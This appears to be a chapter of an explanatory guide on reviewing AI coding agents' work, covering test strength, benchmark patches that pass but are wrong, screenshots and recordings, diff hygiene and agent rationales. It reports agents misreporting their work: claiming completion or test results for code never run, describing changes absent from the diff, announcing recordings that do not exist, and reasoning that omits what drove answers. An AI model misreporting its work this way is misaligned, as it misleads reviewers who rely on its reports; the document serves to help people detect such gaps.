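The agents' mutation score, the share of deliberately introduced bugs that their tests caught, averaged about eight percentage points higher than the humans'. But Claude's tests caught only 0.24 of these bugs per test, compared with 3.43 for the human tests, so a reviewer may have to read many more tests for the same assurance. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) also found Claude's tests broadly comparable to two collections of human-written ones. It used four methods, including mutation testing and checking whether tests failed when the researchers undid past changes to the code.

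Agents do worse when they have to write tests from a description of what a program should do. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), tests written by the model Sol killed 25.5% of mutants when it had a detailed specification, and 4.0% when it had only the developers' documentation. Scores stayed low even when agents could run a correct version of the program. In one example, Sol missed a fault that appeared only with two input files because it had tested the program with one.

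Agents may be better at testing what code does than at working out what it should do, which would explain these results. That weakness would be a problem for bug fixes, where the existing code is wrong. A test derived from the faulty cart code could pass reliably while checking for the incorrect total of $28.

In large projects, a long list of passing tests can hide the same weakness. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) had agents recreate existing software tools without looking at the originals. One large program passed all its agent-written tests, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Trying it on real software exposed missing features that took about another week to implement and debug. The study concluded that confidence in larger programs depended on evidence from outside the agent, such as the original project's tests, manual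 testing and realistic use.

The presence of new tests is therefore a poor guide to whether a fix works. Chen and colleagues compared six models on the same 500 tasks. GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. They then asked four models to write more or fewer test files than usual. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that agents' pull requests had similar merge rates with and without tests, so maintainers don't seem to favour those with tests either.

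### Patches that passed and were still wrong

Even a good fail-then-pass test covers only some of the ways a patch can be wrong. Suppose the agent had recalculated the discount only when the quantity went up. The first cart test would still fail on the old code and pass on the new. But a customer who reduced the quantity from two to one would keep the $2 discount and pay $8 instead of $9. Researchers call this an overfitting patch, which *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) defines as an incorrect patch that passes every available test, including the one that revealed the bug.

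Most measurements of how often this happens use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the issue and the code from before the developers fixed it. The benchmark runs hidden tests from the developers' fix, at least one of which fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. It counts the issue as solved if the agent's code passes them all.

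Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three agents. The benchmark had run only the test files that developers changed in the original fix. When the researchers ran each project's full set of tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They also used a language model to write tests that could distinguish each patch from the developers' fix, and found that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference is not always an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. They estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

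One of their examples involves SymPy, a mathematics library. When the user had turned off automatic evaluation, SymPy rejected valid points with a message that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the unwanted message but also let SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched for errors more aggressively. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents at the end of 2025. For each task, a language model wrote extra tests for code that the original tests had missed. It also wrote plausible but incorrect patches, and then tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.8%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

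In one task, 25 patches passed because the original test used a text password, but they would fail if the password were configured as a number. A first set of generated tests exposed errors in 190 tasks. The extra tests for missed code exposed errors in only slightly more, 198, while adding the tests based on incorrect patches raised the number to 251, which is further evidence that coverage alone is not enough.

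Stronger tests can also reject good patches. The researchers found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' fixes, and they corrected those tests by hand. Even without those tasks, the tests rejected 1,683 patches, about 15% of the original total.

A correct patch may also be unfit to merge. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the benchmark. Some of the rejected pull requests had faults in their core functionality or broke other code, and others were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions.

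The maintainers didn't know which pull requests came from AI. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already merged, but accepted only 68% of them, so METR adjusted its estimate for this strictness. Unlike most human contributors, the agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

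The agents in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones. But a wrong patch from any model passes for the same reason, which is that the tests don't include the case it gets wrong.

A failing test can also be misleading. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks a model had often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution with any other name would fail. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of these tasks had overly strict tests,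 and others had tests so limited that incomplete fixes could pass. A reviewer who sees a failure should read the message before concluding that the patch is wrong.

### Connecting each requirement to evidence

Passing tests cover only what someone thought to test. One response is to list what the change must do and then look for evidence for each item. *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, written by Nakul Pandey for the software company Salesforce, describes a workflow of this kind for coding agents. Pandey starts from the case of an agent that misreads an ambiguous requirement and then writes code and tests that agree with its misreading.

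His team therefore has the agents write a specification before any code. It contains the criteria for success, the assumptions, the open questions and the ways the feature might fail. Agents look up answers that already exist in the code or documentation, and people decide questions about what the product should do. The agents turn the criteria into tests, confirm that those tests fail for the expected reason, and only then write the code. A "Compliance Matrix" finally links each criterion to the code that implements it and the test that supports it. For the cart, it might look like this:

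| Requirement | Code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The discount is right after the quantity goes up | New line in `set_quantity` | Fail-then-pass test: $28 before, $27 after |
| The discount is right after the quantity goes down | New line in `set_quantity` | None yet |
| Carts saved before the fix show the right total | None | None yet |
| The coupon covers every item in the cart | `apply_coupon` and `set_quantity` | The shop's developer still has to confirm the rule |

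The table shows which tests are missing. A log of 42 passing tests looks the same whether or not one of them covers old carts, but the table has an empty row for old carts. The reviewer can ask for the missing evidence or decide that the risk is acceptable.

Pandey's team tried the workflow on a control that lets users of a mobile app design tool disconnect a property from its data source. The team had to decide only whether disconnecting should clear the whole value or keep any fixed text in it. They chose to clear it, which contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification. The workflow updated the criteria and tests before the agents continued. The run ended with more than 4,500 passing tests and evidence for every criterion, but those tests could not have determined what disconnecting should do.

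This is a company's account of its own workflow, with two work items and no comparison with ordinary review. Reviewers also need to check the links in such a table, because an agent could wrongly cite `test_coupon_applied_last` as evidence for the first row. The table will also leave out any requirement that nobody wrote down. The cart table doesn't mention sales tax, for example, but someone who knows the business could notice the omission more easily in a list of four requirements than in the code for 42 tests.

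## What does a screenshot or recording prove about an interface change?

The tests for the cart fix call Python functions and never open the shop's website, so they could all pass while customers still see the wrong total. Suppose a script on the page updates the total as soon as a customer changes the quantity, using the discount the page received when it loaded. After the agent's fix, the server calculates $27, but the script still subtracts the old $2 discount from $30, so the customer sees $28 until they reload the page.

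To find this fault, someone has to use the page. An agent can do that and give the reviewer a screenshot or a recording.

### How an agent takes a screenshot

The agent starts the application, usually on the machine where it is working. It then controls a browser by typing commands, saves an image and attaches it to the pull request. Willison released a tool called Rodney for the browser steps in February 2026. With a test cart that already holds two items and the coupon, an agent could run:

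```
rodney start
rodney open http://localhost:8000/cart
rodney click '#increase-quantity'
rodney assert 'document.querySelector("#total").textContent' '$27'
rodney screenshot cart-after.png
rodney stop
```

The first two commands launch Chrome and open the cart. The third presses the button that raises the quantity to three. The `assert` command reads the total from the page and returns exit code 0 if the total is $27 and 1 otherwise. With the faulty script, it would return 1. The last two commands save an image and close the browser.

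The assertion checks one exact value, while the image lets a person notice problems that nobody thought to check for, such as a banner covering the payment button. Rodney's manual on pkg.go.dev lists other checks, including whether an element is visible. Willison's *Rodney v0.4.0* (2026) reports that the release added a separate exit code, 2, for errors, so a reviewer reading the log can tell a wrong total from a browser that failed to start. The release also added commands to clear the browser's cache, which could otherwise supply an old copy of the page's script.

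Cursor says its agents start the application, click through it and attach screenshots, videos and references to logs. Users can choose to include these in GitHub pull request descriptions, but GitHub requires images to have public addresses. Test data is therefore safer than a screenshot of a real customer's cart, which would be a privacy risk.

The reviewer also has to be able to open the file. Until then, a recording mentioned in the agent's closing message is only a claim. In the forum thread *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR*, a user described agents that reported recording the screen but left no recording anyone could view.

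### Before-and-after pairs

An image of the fixed cart doesn't show that the total was ever wrong. A second image, from the old code, does the same job as the first half of a fail-then-pass test. The two images need to match in everything except the code:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | `9b3e7d0` | `4f1c2ab` |
| Page | `/cart` | `/cart` |
| Starting data | Two items at $10, 10% coupon | Two items at $10, 10% coupon |
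| Window size | 1280 × 720 | 1280 × 720 |
| User | Test customer, signed in | Test customer, signed in |
| Action | Raise quantity to three | Raise quantity to three |
| Total on the page | $28 | $27 |

If the customer in the second image had a store credit of $1, the page would show $27 even with the bug. As with a test run, the second image must also come after the agent's last edit. The images rarely show these details, so the reviewer needs them in a caption, and preferably also in the log of the commands that produced the images.

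Pull requests often don't show what the interface looked like before the change. *An Empirical Study of Visual Artifacts in Pull Request Descriptions* (Hao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined about 2.5 million human-written pull requests from 647 projects where images are common, and found that 13.3% contained an image, animation or video. The researchers labelled a sample of 1,113 by hand. Pull request authors had included 39.1% of the still images to confirm that a fix or change worked, but only 15.9% of still images and 6.8% of videos showed the earlier state. Without an image or recording of that state, the researchers point out, a reviewer has to run the old code or trust the pull request author.

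Almost a quarter of the still images contained mainly text, such as logs, code or error messages. Reviewers can't search or copy text in an image, so a terminal log is more useful as text.

Hao and colleagues also compared 891 pull requests that had images or videos with 1,782 similar ones that had none. The first group received 43% more comments, and 4.7% of them had a visual fix after review, compared with 1.2% of the others. The time to merge didn't differ significantly. The researchers matched the two groups by project, type of change and size, but not by whether the change affected the interface, so reviewers may have discussed appearance more in the first group because more of those changes affected it.

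The study provides little evidence about agents, because only 18.3% of their pull requests in those projects contained images. More than half of the image files were SVGs, a format that people in the study used almost entirely for badges, logos and icons. The researchers suggest that screenshots may matter more when an agent wrote the change, because a person who attaches one has seen the change running, whereas the reviewer of an agent's pull request may be the first person to see it.

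### What a still image leaves out

If the agent reloaded the cart before taking the screenshot, the image would show $27 even with the faulty script, because the page would have fetched the new discount from the server. An uncut recording of the quantity change would show whether the total was right immediately or only after a reload.

Reloading can also expose a fault. Suppose the page's script is correct but the server still saves the old discount. The customer would see $27 on the page and then pay $28 at the checkout. A good recording of the cart would show the total after the quantity change and again after a reload. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) illustrates a similar check: a separate testing agent edits a title, saves it and reloads the page. If the result is wrong, the coding agent receives the recorded actions and screenshots and tries again.

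A screenshot of the cart would miss other faults too:

| Possible fault | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The total flashes up as $30 before changing to $27 | A recording |
| The quantity button works with a mouse but not a keyboard | A trial using only the keyboard |
| The quantity button has no name for a screen reader to read aloud | The accessibility tree, the description of the page that a browser gives to screen readers |
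| A banner covers the total on a phone | A screenshot at phone width |
| An expired coupon makes the page go blank | A trial with an expired coupon |
| The page shows $27 but the shop saves $28 | A reload, or a direct look at the database |

### Recordings, live previews and image comparison

Recordings are the easiest of these to automate. In *Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video* (2026), Willison introduces a command that films a browser following a "storyboard", a text file listing what to click, type and wait for. The file can also start the application and set the window size. Willison asked an agent to review the changes on a branch, create a demonstration database and record the new features. The agent wrote the whole storyboard, and the video shows pasted rows appearing first in a preview and then in a table.

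Reviewers should get the storyboard as well as the video. Willison's example replaces the browser's clipboard with a stand-in, which viewers can't tell from the video, so the "Copied" message on the page doesn't prove that copying works in an ordinary browser.

Forestwalk's *Coding Agents Gotta Attach Demo Videos* argues that screenshots don't show flicker, confusing sequences of steps or needless animation. The company has agents attach videos to changes that affect users, and notes that the script behind a video can also serve as an automated test. The article offers no measurements. Videos take longer to check than images, and they show only the steps the agent chose.

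A live preview is a running copy of the changed application, so the cart's reviewer could open an old saved cart or try an expired coupon without asking the agent for another recording. But someone has to host the preview and fill it with realistic data, and the reviewer has to spend time using it. Forestwalk found that opening a preview for every tiny fix became a bottleneck.

Automated image comparison, usually called visual regression testing, can catch unintended changes. A tool takes screenshots of many pages or components before and after a code change and highlights the differences. For the cart, it would flag the new total, and it might also show that the fix had shifted the layout of the order history. A person has to decide which differences are mistakes.

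Watanabe, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *What Are Developers Actually Discussing When Visual Regression Tests Fail?*, studied 307 pull requests in which people had linked to results from Chromatic, a visual regression testing service. Most of the 189 issues they classified concerned layout, general appearance or colour, but 17 involved content that had disappeared and 13 involved a component in the wrong state. In one case, a colour had changed because of an earlier pull request to seemingly unrelated files.

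The comparison also has drawbacks. In five of the 189 cases, the tool flagged a change that people could barely see or couldn't see at all. Pages can vary from run to run because their images and scripts load at different speeds. *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests* (2021) gives this as one reason an interface test can pass and then fail on identical code.

Merged pull requests with Chromatic links took a median of 4.5 days to resolve, compared with 1.2 days for those with ordinary images. The pull requests with Chromatic links were also larger, so Watanabe and colleagues don't conclude that the tool caused the delay.

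When someone approves a difference, the new image becomes the standard for later comparisons. A careless approval therefore has the same effect as regenerating a golden file.

### One developer's rules

*Bring Receipts* (Grebenyuk, 2026) describes a way to combine these kinds of evidence. Agents write most of Grebenyuk's code for iPhone and iPad apps. An agent must reproduce a bug before fixing it, and it stops if it can't. After the fix, it provides before-and-after screenshots, or a recording with the steps and logs beside it if a still image can't show the change. Where the logic is testable, the agent also adds a test that fails without the fix and passes with it. It checks other parts of the app that the change might affect, and more of them when the risk is higher.

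One fix changed the layout of a podcast player for right-to-left languages. The "before" screenshot shows the remaining time on the left of the progress bar and the elapsed time on the right, and the "after" screenshot shows them swapped. Grebenyuk considered these screenshots enough proof for a layout fix.

Under these rules, low-risk changes can merge without anyone reading the code, though a person still looks at the evidence and takes responsibility for the merge. Medium-risk changes need one code reviewer and high-risk changes need two. The agent suggests a rating, and a script that examines the diff can raise that rating but not lower it. The script is necessary because, as Grebenyuk notes, screenshots don't show what else the diff touched. Purchases always count as high risk, so the cart fix would probably need two reviewers no matter how good its screenshots were.

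This is one developer's account of a practice that is still changing, and it doesn't include how many faults got through. Grebenyuk reports that an automated reviewer raised concerns about 1 of 11 recent pull requests, down from 10 of 23 earlier ones, but attributes the drop to having an agent review the code before opening the pull request, so it isn't evidence that the screenshots helped.

### Can a model check the images?

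An agent may not look at what it has built. *AnimWeb-Bench* (2026) includes a log in which Codex created an animated web page from a video and returned the page without viewing it. In another setting, the agent recorded its page, compared frames with the original video and corrected the code before finishing.

Looking at the page helps only if the model sees it correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common of these errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. More reasoning helped much less with images than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score for consistently correct answers fell by 42.4 percentage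 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only 3.1 points on vision tasks.

The 73% figure is a share of the mistakes, so it doesn't mean that models misread most images. Over half of the questions included an image, and the researchers had chosen questions that at least one model had got wrong. The images were general pictures, such as coffee mugs and neon signs, and the models had no tools. An agent checking the cart can read the total directly from the page, as Rodney's `assert` command does, instead of relying on an image.

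*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated methods with human judgments of 120 completed runs by agents operating ordinary software. A model that examined screenshots and the log of actions agreed with people on 95 runs, while programs that inspected the application's data directly agreed on 113. Some errors were nearly invisible on screen, such as typing two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. The programs had agreed with people only 85.2% of the time before the researchers' system found and repaired faults in them.

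An unsaved edit can look exactly like a saved one, so newer models, even if they read screens better, would still need to look beyond the screen to know whether an edit had been saved. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often an automated judge accepted failed runs. A Gemini 3 Flash judge that saw only the observations supplied to it accepted 15.4% of failed runs on phone tasks and 27.9% on desktop tasks. When the same model could also look for evidence in files, databases and the live interface, the rates fell to 7.7% and 13.9%. Part of the improvement came from the model leaving about a fifth of runs undecided, which the researchers counted as rejections.

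A model judging a web page can also learn more by using the page than by looking at a screenshot. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a judge that scored web pages from screenshots and source code. It ranked eight models much as people did, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, which are closer to what a reviewer has to decide. A static image also can't show a menu that appears only after a click. The team then built a judge that planned a series of clicks and other actions, ran them in a browser and examined the recording. Its scores worked better as a training signal than those of the earlier judges, which models had learned to raise by writing longer code.

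Screenshots can also be a poor guide for repairs. In *LiveWorkspace* (2026), GPT-5.2 tried to correct web pages that didn't match a design. After one round of repair based on screenshots, an average of 14.6 elements per page had new defects. When it worked from a structured list of the visual differences instead, the average was about five. An agent that corrects the cart's total from a screenshot may therefore introduce a defect elsewhere on the page.

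Some checks still require looking at the rendered page. Wei and colleagues set aside 17 tasks that programs couldn't fully verify. In a diagram editor, for example, a program can find two boxes and an arrow in the file but may not be able to determine whether the arrow appears to connect them. In the shop, a program can confirm that the saved total is $27, but a person looking at the page is more likely to notice that the total is unreadable against a new background.

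## What do the diff and the agent's stated reasons tell a reviewer?

A screenshot can show that the cart's total is now $27, but not what the agent changed or why. The diff records the changes, but a reviewer has to rely on the agent's own claims for the reasons.

### What makes a diff clean?

A reviewer can miss an important line in a long diff. A clean diff has a single purpose, so the reviewer can check each line against that purpose. The table shows what a clean diff excludes.

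| A clean diff has | The cart fix would break this rule if the agent also |
|---|---|
| One purpose | Changed the shipping rates |
| No unrelated reformatting | Adjusted the spacing throughout the cart file |
| No leftover files | Submitted `debug_cart.py`, a script it wrote to print totals |
| No refactoring mixed with the fix | Moved the code that calculates totals into a new file |

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. Tests for the fix belong in the same diff, because the reviewer needs them to judge the fix.

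The one-line cart fix shown earlier assumes that every cart has a coupon rate. If carts without a coupon have none, the fix might need five lines:

```
 def set_quantity(cart, n):
     cart.quantity = n
+    # The stored discount belongs to the old quantity.
+    if cart.coupon_rate:
+        cart.discount = cart.subtotal() * cart.coupon_rate
+    else:
+        cart.discount = 0
```

With one fail-then-pass test, this is still a quick read. Now suppose the agent also tidied the spacing in the rest of the file. The diff grows by 300 lines, and one of the changes is this:

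```
-        return round( self.subtotal()-self.discount, 2 )
+        return round(self.subtotal() - self.discount)
```

The agent also dropped the `2` in what looks like another spacing change, so the shop now rounds totals to whole dollars. A customer who should pay $26.55 pays $27. The cart test still passes because its total is a whole number of dollars. A reviewer would probably notice this line in a short diff, but could easily miss it among 300 harmless ones.

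The reviewer can run `git diff -w` to make Git, the usual version-control software, ignore spacing. This would hide most of the 300 lines and leave the rounding change visible. It helps less if the agent also changed quotation marks or split long lines. It is better for the agent to run a formatting tool and submit the result as a separate pull request. The reviewer can then run the same tool on the old code and check that the output matches the pull request.

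Refactoring is harder to check. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* cites work by Dristi and Dwyer showing that refactorings by language models can pass the existing tests and still change what the code does. Any change in behaviour is a mistake if the pull request contains only refactoring, but if the agent also includes a fix, the reviewer has to work out which changes in behaviour it intended.

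### Change size and mixed changes

Research on code review, most of it from before coding agents, supports keeping changes small. According to studies cited in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, larger changes take longer to review and are more likely to contain defects. *Modern Code Review*, a teaching text, says reviewers become much less effective beyond 200 to 400 lines. It cites a study of 212,687 pull requests in which 66% to 75% of the defects that reviewers found were in pull requests of that size. This doesn't prove that reviewers miss more defects in larger pull requests, because the percentage also depends on how much of the code was in pull requests of each size.

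The number of changed lines is also only a rough guide to how hard a change is to review. Renaming one function in 300 places may be easier to review than 30 new lines of tax rules. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) suggests also looking at how many files and commits (saved steps in the change history) an agent's pull request contains, and says that pull requests that delete a lot of code or change many files may need closer review.

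Pull requests made with agents often combine several kinds of work. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) classified 213 merged pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, and found that 39.9% had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of a human-written sample. The most common combinations were a feature, a refactoring or a bug fix together with tests, so the difference is less worrying than it sounds.

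Agents seem to mix refactoring into bug fixes less often than people do. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) found such refactoring in 21.4% of 3,691 agent-written patches for resolving issues, and more often in human developers' patches. The affected agent patches contained about three refactorings each. A rule against mixed changes therefore makes sense for human authors as well.

An agent can also make unrequested additions when it tries to be thorough. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system in which one model questions an agent's plan and another challenges the questions. In one task, the agent had to add an option for writing tables in Astropy, an astronomy library. Working alone, it produced a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. In the review system, a model asked what would happen if a user called the `read()` function separately. The agent added a `read()` method and removed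 an existing setting, and the resulting 32-line patch failed. The paper attributes the failure to these extra changes. This is a single case, but the same could happen when a human reviewer asks "what if?" and the agent treats the question as an instruction.

A reviewer can look for unnecessary changes by removing part of a patch and checking whether the rest still works. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* bases its measurements on this idea. The result depends on the tests, though. If someone deleted the `else` branch from the cart fix, the cart test would still pass because it doesn't include a cart without a coupon. That pass wouldn't show whether the branch is unnecessary or a test for it is missing.

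### Why maintainers reject agents' pull requests

Watanabe, Li and colleagues compared 567 Claude Code pull requests from early 2025 with 567 that the same developers had made without the tool. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. The researchers also read the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests to find out why projects had turned them down.

Nobody explained the decision in 64.1% of the rejections. The most common stated reason, at 12.0%, was that the project had chosen another solution. Another 5.4% were pull requests opened only to trigger automatic checks, and 3.3% were too large. One maintainer closed a large pull request in favour of smaller, more focused ones.

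Watanabe and colleagues report that pull requests rejected for poor design often lacked a rationale. Reviewers then had to guess why the agent had chosen its approach, and could reject a sound solution because they didn't understand it. The evidence is thin, since design was the stated reason for only two of the 92 rejections. The lack of a rationale may also have contributed to some of the unexplained rejections, but the data can't show whether it did.

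The descriptions made with Claude Code had a median length of 355 words, compared with 56 for the others. An agent can describe every edit at length without explaining why it chose the design.

Later studies also found many unexplained rejections. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 67.9% of rejected pull requests had no clear feedback. Reviewers cited size and a lack of confidence in AI only when rejecting agents' pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejections and found signs of technical failure, such as failing tests, in 35.7%. Another 31.2% stemmed from the project's workflow, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

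*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that 23% of 600 rejected agent pull requests duplicated an existing one, so a cleaner diff or a better explanation would not have gotten all 600 merged. But size may matter more than the stated reasons suggest. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Ehsani and colleagues in which projects merged larger agent changes less often.

### What a useful rationale contains

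*Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) divides the rationale for a code change into components such as the goal, the need for the change, constraints, alternatives and side effects. It uses a list that Al Safwan and colleagues developed from earlier research and from surveys and interviews with practitioners.

Developers often state the goal of a change without explaining why it was needed. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) examined 277 changes to "skills", which are reusable instructions for agents. The messages attached to the changes stated a goal in 76.2% of cases, but explained why the change was necessary in only 15.2%. For example, "Fix the coupon total" states a goal but doesn't tell the reviewer what was wrong.

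Watanabe and colleagues propose that agents attach a "confidence card" with the plan they followed, their main assumptions, the alternatives they considered and the edge cases they know about. For a bug fix, the cause and the evidence for it are also important. A rationale for the cart could contain these entries:

| Part | Entry for the cart fix | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The shop stores the discount in dollars when the customer enters the coupon, and `set_quantity` doesn't update it. | Read the two functions. |
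| Evidence | On the old code, raising the quantity from two to three gives $28, and the stored discount is still $2. | Run the new test on the old code. |
| Alternative rejected | Never store the discount. The receipt code reads the stored amount, so this would affect receipts too. | Open the receipt code. |
| Assumption | The coupon covers every item in the cart. | Ask someone who knows the coupon rule. |
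| Known gap | A cart saved before the fix keeps its old discount until the quantity changes. | Accept this or ask for a repair. |

An agent's admission that something is missing may be more believable than its claim that everything works. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the record of their work. It found nine unsupported reports, all claiming that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the record. The numbers are small, and an honest list of gaps can still omit one that the agent never noticed.

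In one of the nine reports, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that its final program produced the required output for two test cases, but it had never run that version of the program. An agent should therefore specify which version of the code its evidence comes from, both in its rationale and in its test logs.

### Two fixes for the same symptom

A stated cause is particularly useful when a wrong fix and a right one look the same on screen. Suppose the cart page reapplies the customer's coupon every time it loads. An agent could correct the visible total by making the page refresh after each change of quantity, or by recalculating the discount from the current subtotal. The customer would see $27 in both cases, and screenshots of the two fixes would be identical.

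| | Refresh the page | Recalculate the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cause | The page is showing an old total. | `set_quantity` leaves the old discount in place. |
| If this is the cause, the old code's own total before a refresh should be | $27 | $28 |
| Total on the page after the fix | $27 | $27 |
| Total after a quantity change in the shop's phone app | $28 | $27 |

Unlike the third row, the second row distinguishes between the two fixes. The fail-then-pass test calls `set_quantity` directly, without opening the page, and it got $28 on the old code. So the shop's own total was wrong, and the page was displaying it accurately. The refresh would only hide the fault from people using the website. The phone app never loads the page, so its customers would still pay $28.

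If the agent doesn't state the cause of a bug, a reviewer might be suspicious of a refresh in the diff but would have to work out what the agent thought was wrong. A correct explanation of the cause also helps the reviewer decide where else to look. If `set_quantity` leaves an old discount behind, the function that removes an item from the cart might do the same.

### When the description doesn't match the diff

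Grebenyuk argues that a pull request's description now matters more than its diff. Pull requests from Grebenyuk's agents give the root cause, the risk, the steps for testing and the results. If reviewers rely more on the description, errors in it will do more harm.

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in 23,247 pull requests from the AIDev dataset. It scored each pull request on three simple checks: whether the description was long enough for the amount of code, whether the agent had changed the kinds of files it mentioned, such as tests, and whether the wording suited the type of task. It classed the 406 pull requests (1.7%) with low scores as badly mismatched.

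The researchers also read 974 pull requests and found 432 with at least a partial mismatch. They sorted these into eight types, of which three were common:

- Phantom changes (45.4%): the description claims work that isn't in the diff. The agent might say it added a test for expired coupons when the diff has no such test.
- Understated scope (22.0%): the description leaves out a significant change, such as new rounding in the cart total.
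- Placeholder or incomplete text (18.8%): the description is generic, for example "I'm starting to work on it".

Projects merged 28.3% of the badly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Among those they merged, the mismatched ones took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 for the rest. The results varied a lot between agents:

| Agent | Badly mismatched | Merged if mismatched | Merged otherwise |
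|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| Codex | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 406 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

More than half of the mismatched pull requests came from Copilot, and projects merged only eight of those. Some may have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). If an agent announced a change but never made it, the project had nothing to merge, so the low merge rate wouldn't show that reviewers lost trust in the agent because of a false description.

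The link between mismatches and lower merge rates remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But the study was observational, so it can't show that the descriptions caused the rejections. Only the differences for Copilot and Codex were statistically significant.

The 1.7% figure is also uncertain. On 600 pull requests that the researchers labelled by hand, about a quarter of the score's warnings were false, and the score missed 45% of the real mismatches. It can't detect a description that mentions the right files but gets the facts wrong.

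Most descriptions probably match their diffs in a general way. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* used language models to measure how similar descriptions and diffs were in meaning. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.94 on one measure, and human ones averaged 0.93. A description can score high even if one sentence is false, because a description that claims a discount test the diff doesn't contain is still about discounts.

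A reviewer can catch both phantom changes and understated scope by checking the description and the diff against each other. They first look in the diff for the lines that carry out each claim, then look in the description for a mention of each changed file. The first check would expose the missing test for expired coupons, and the second could expose a file the agent never mentioned. To find the new rounding, the reviewer has to check the changes within each file as well, because the agent made that change in the same file as the fix.

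Software could do some of this. Estes and colleagues suggest checking a phrase such as "focused fix" against the list of changed files, and "tests pass" against the recorded test runs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a similar recommendation from Tang and colleagues that agents' status reports link to commands, diffs and environment checks.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

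A description can match the diff and still misstate why the agent made the change. An agent might have copied the cart fix from an old branch, then explained it as though it had traced the bug itself.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a trajectory may contain some of that text. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. A common test is to add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out part of what led to the answer.

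*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises several such studies. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. Young found that faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 models with publicly downloadable weights. In another study, training that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) warns that the result can change with the classifier that judges the reasoning.

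A model can also mention something in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this difference in open-weight models. A reviewer who sees only the pull request gets the final text, so they could miss an admission in the trajectory.

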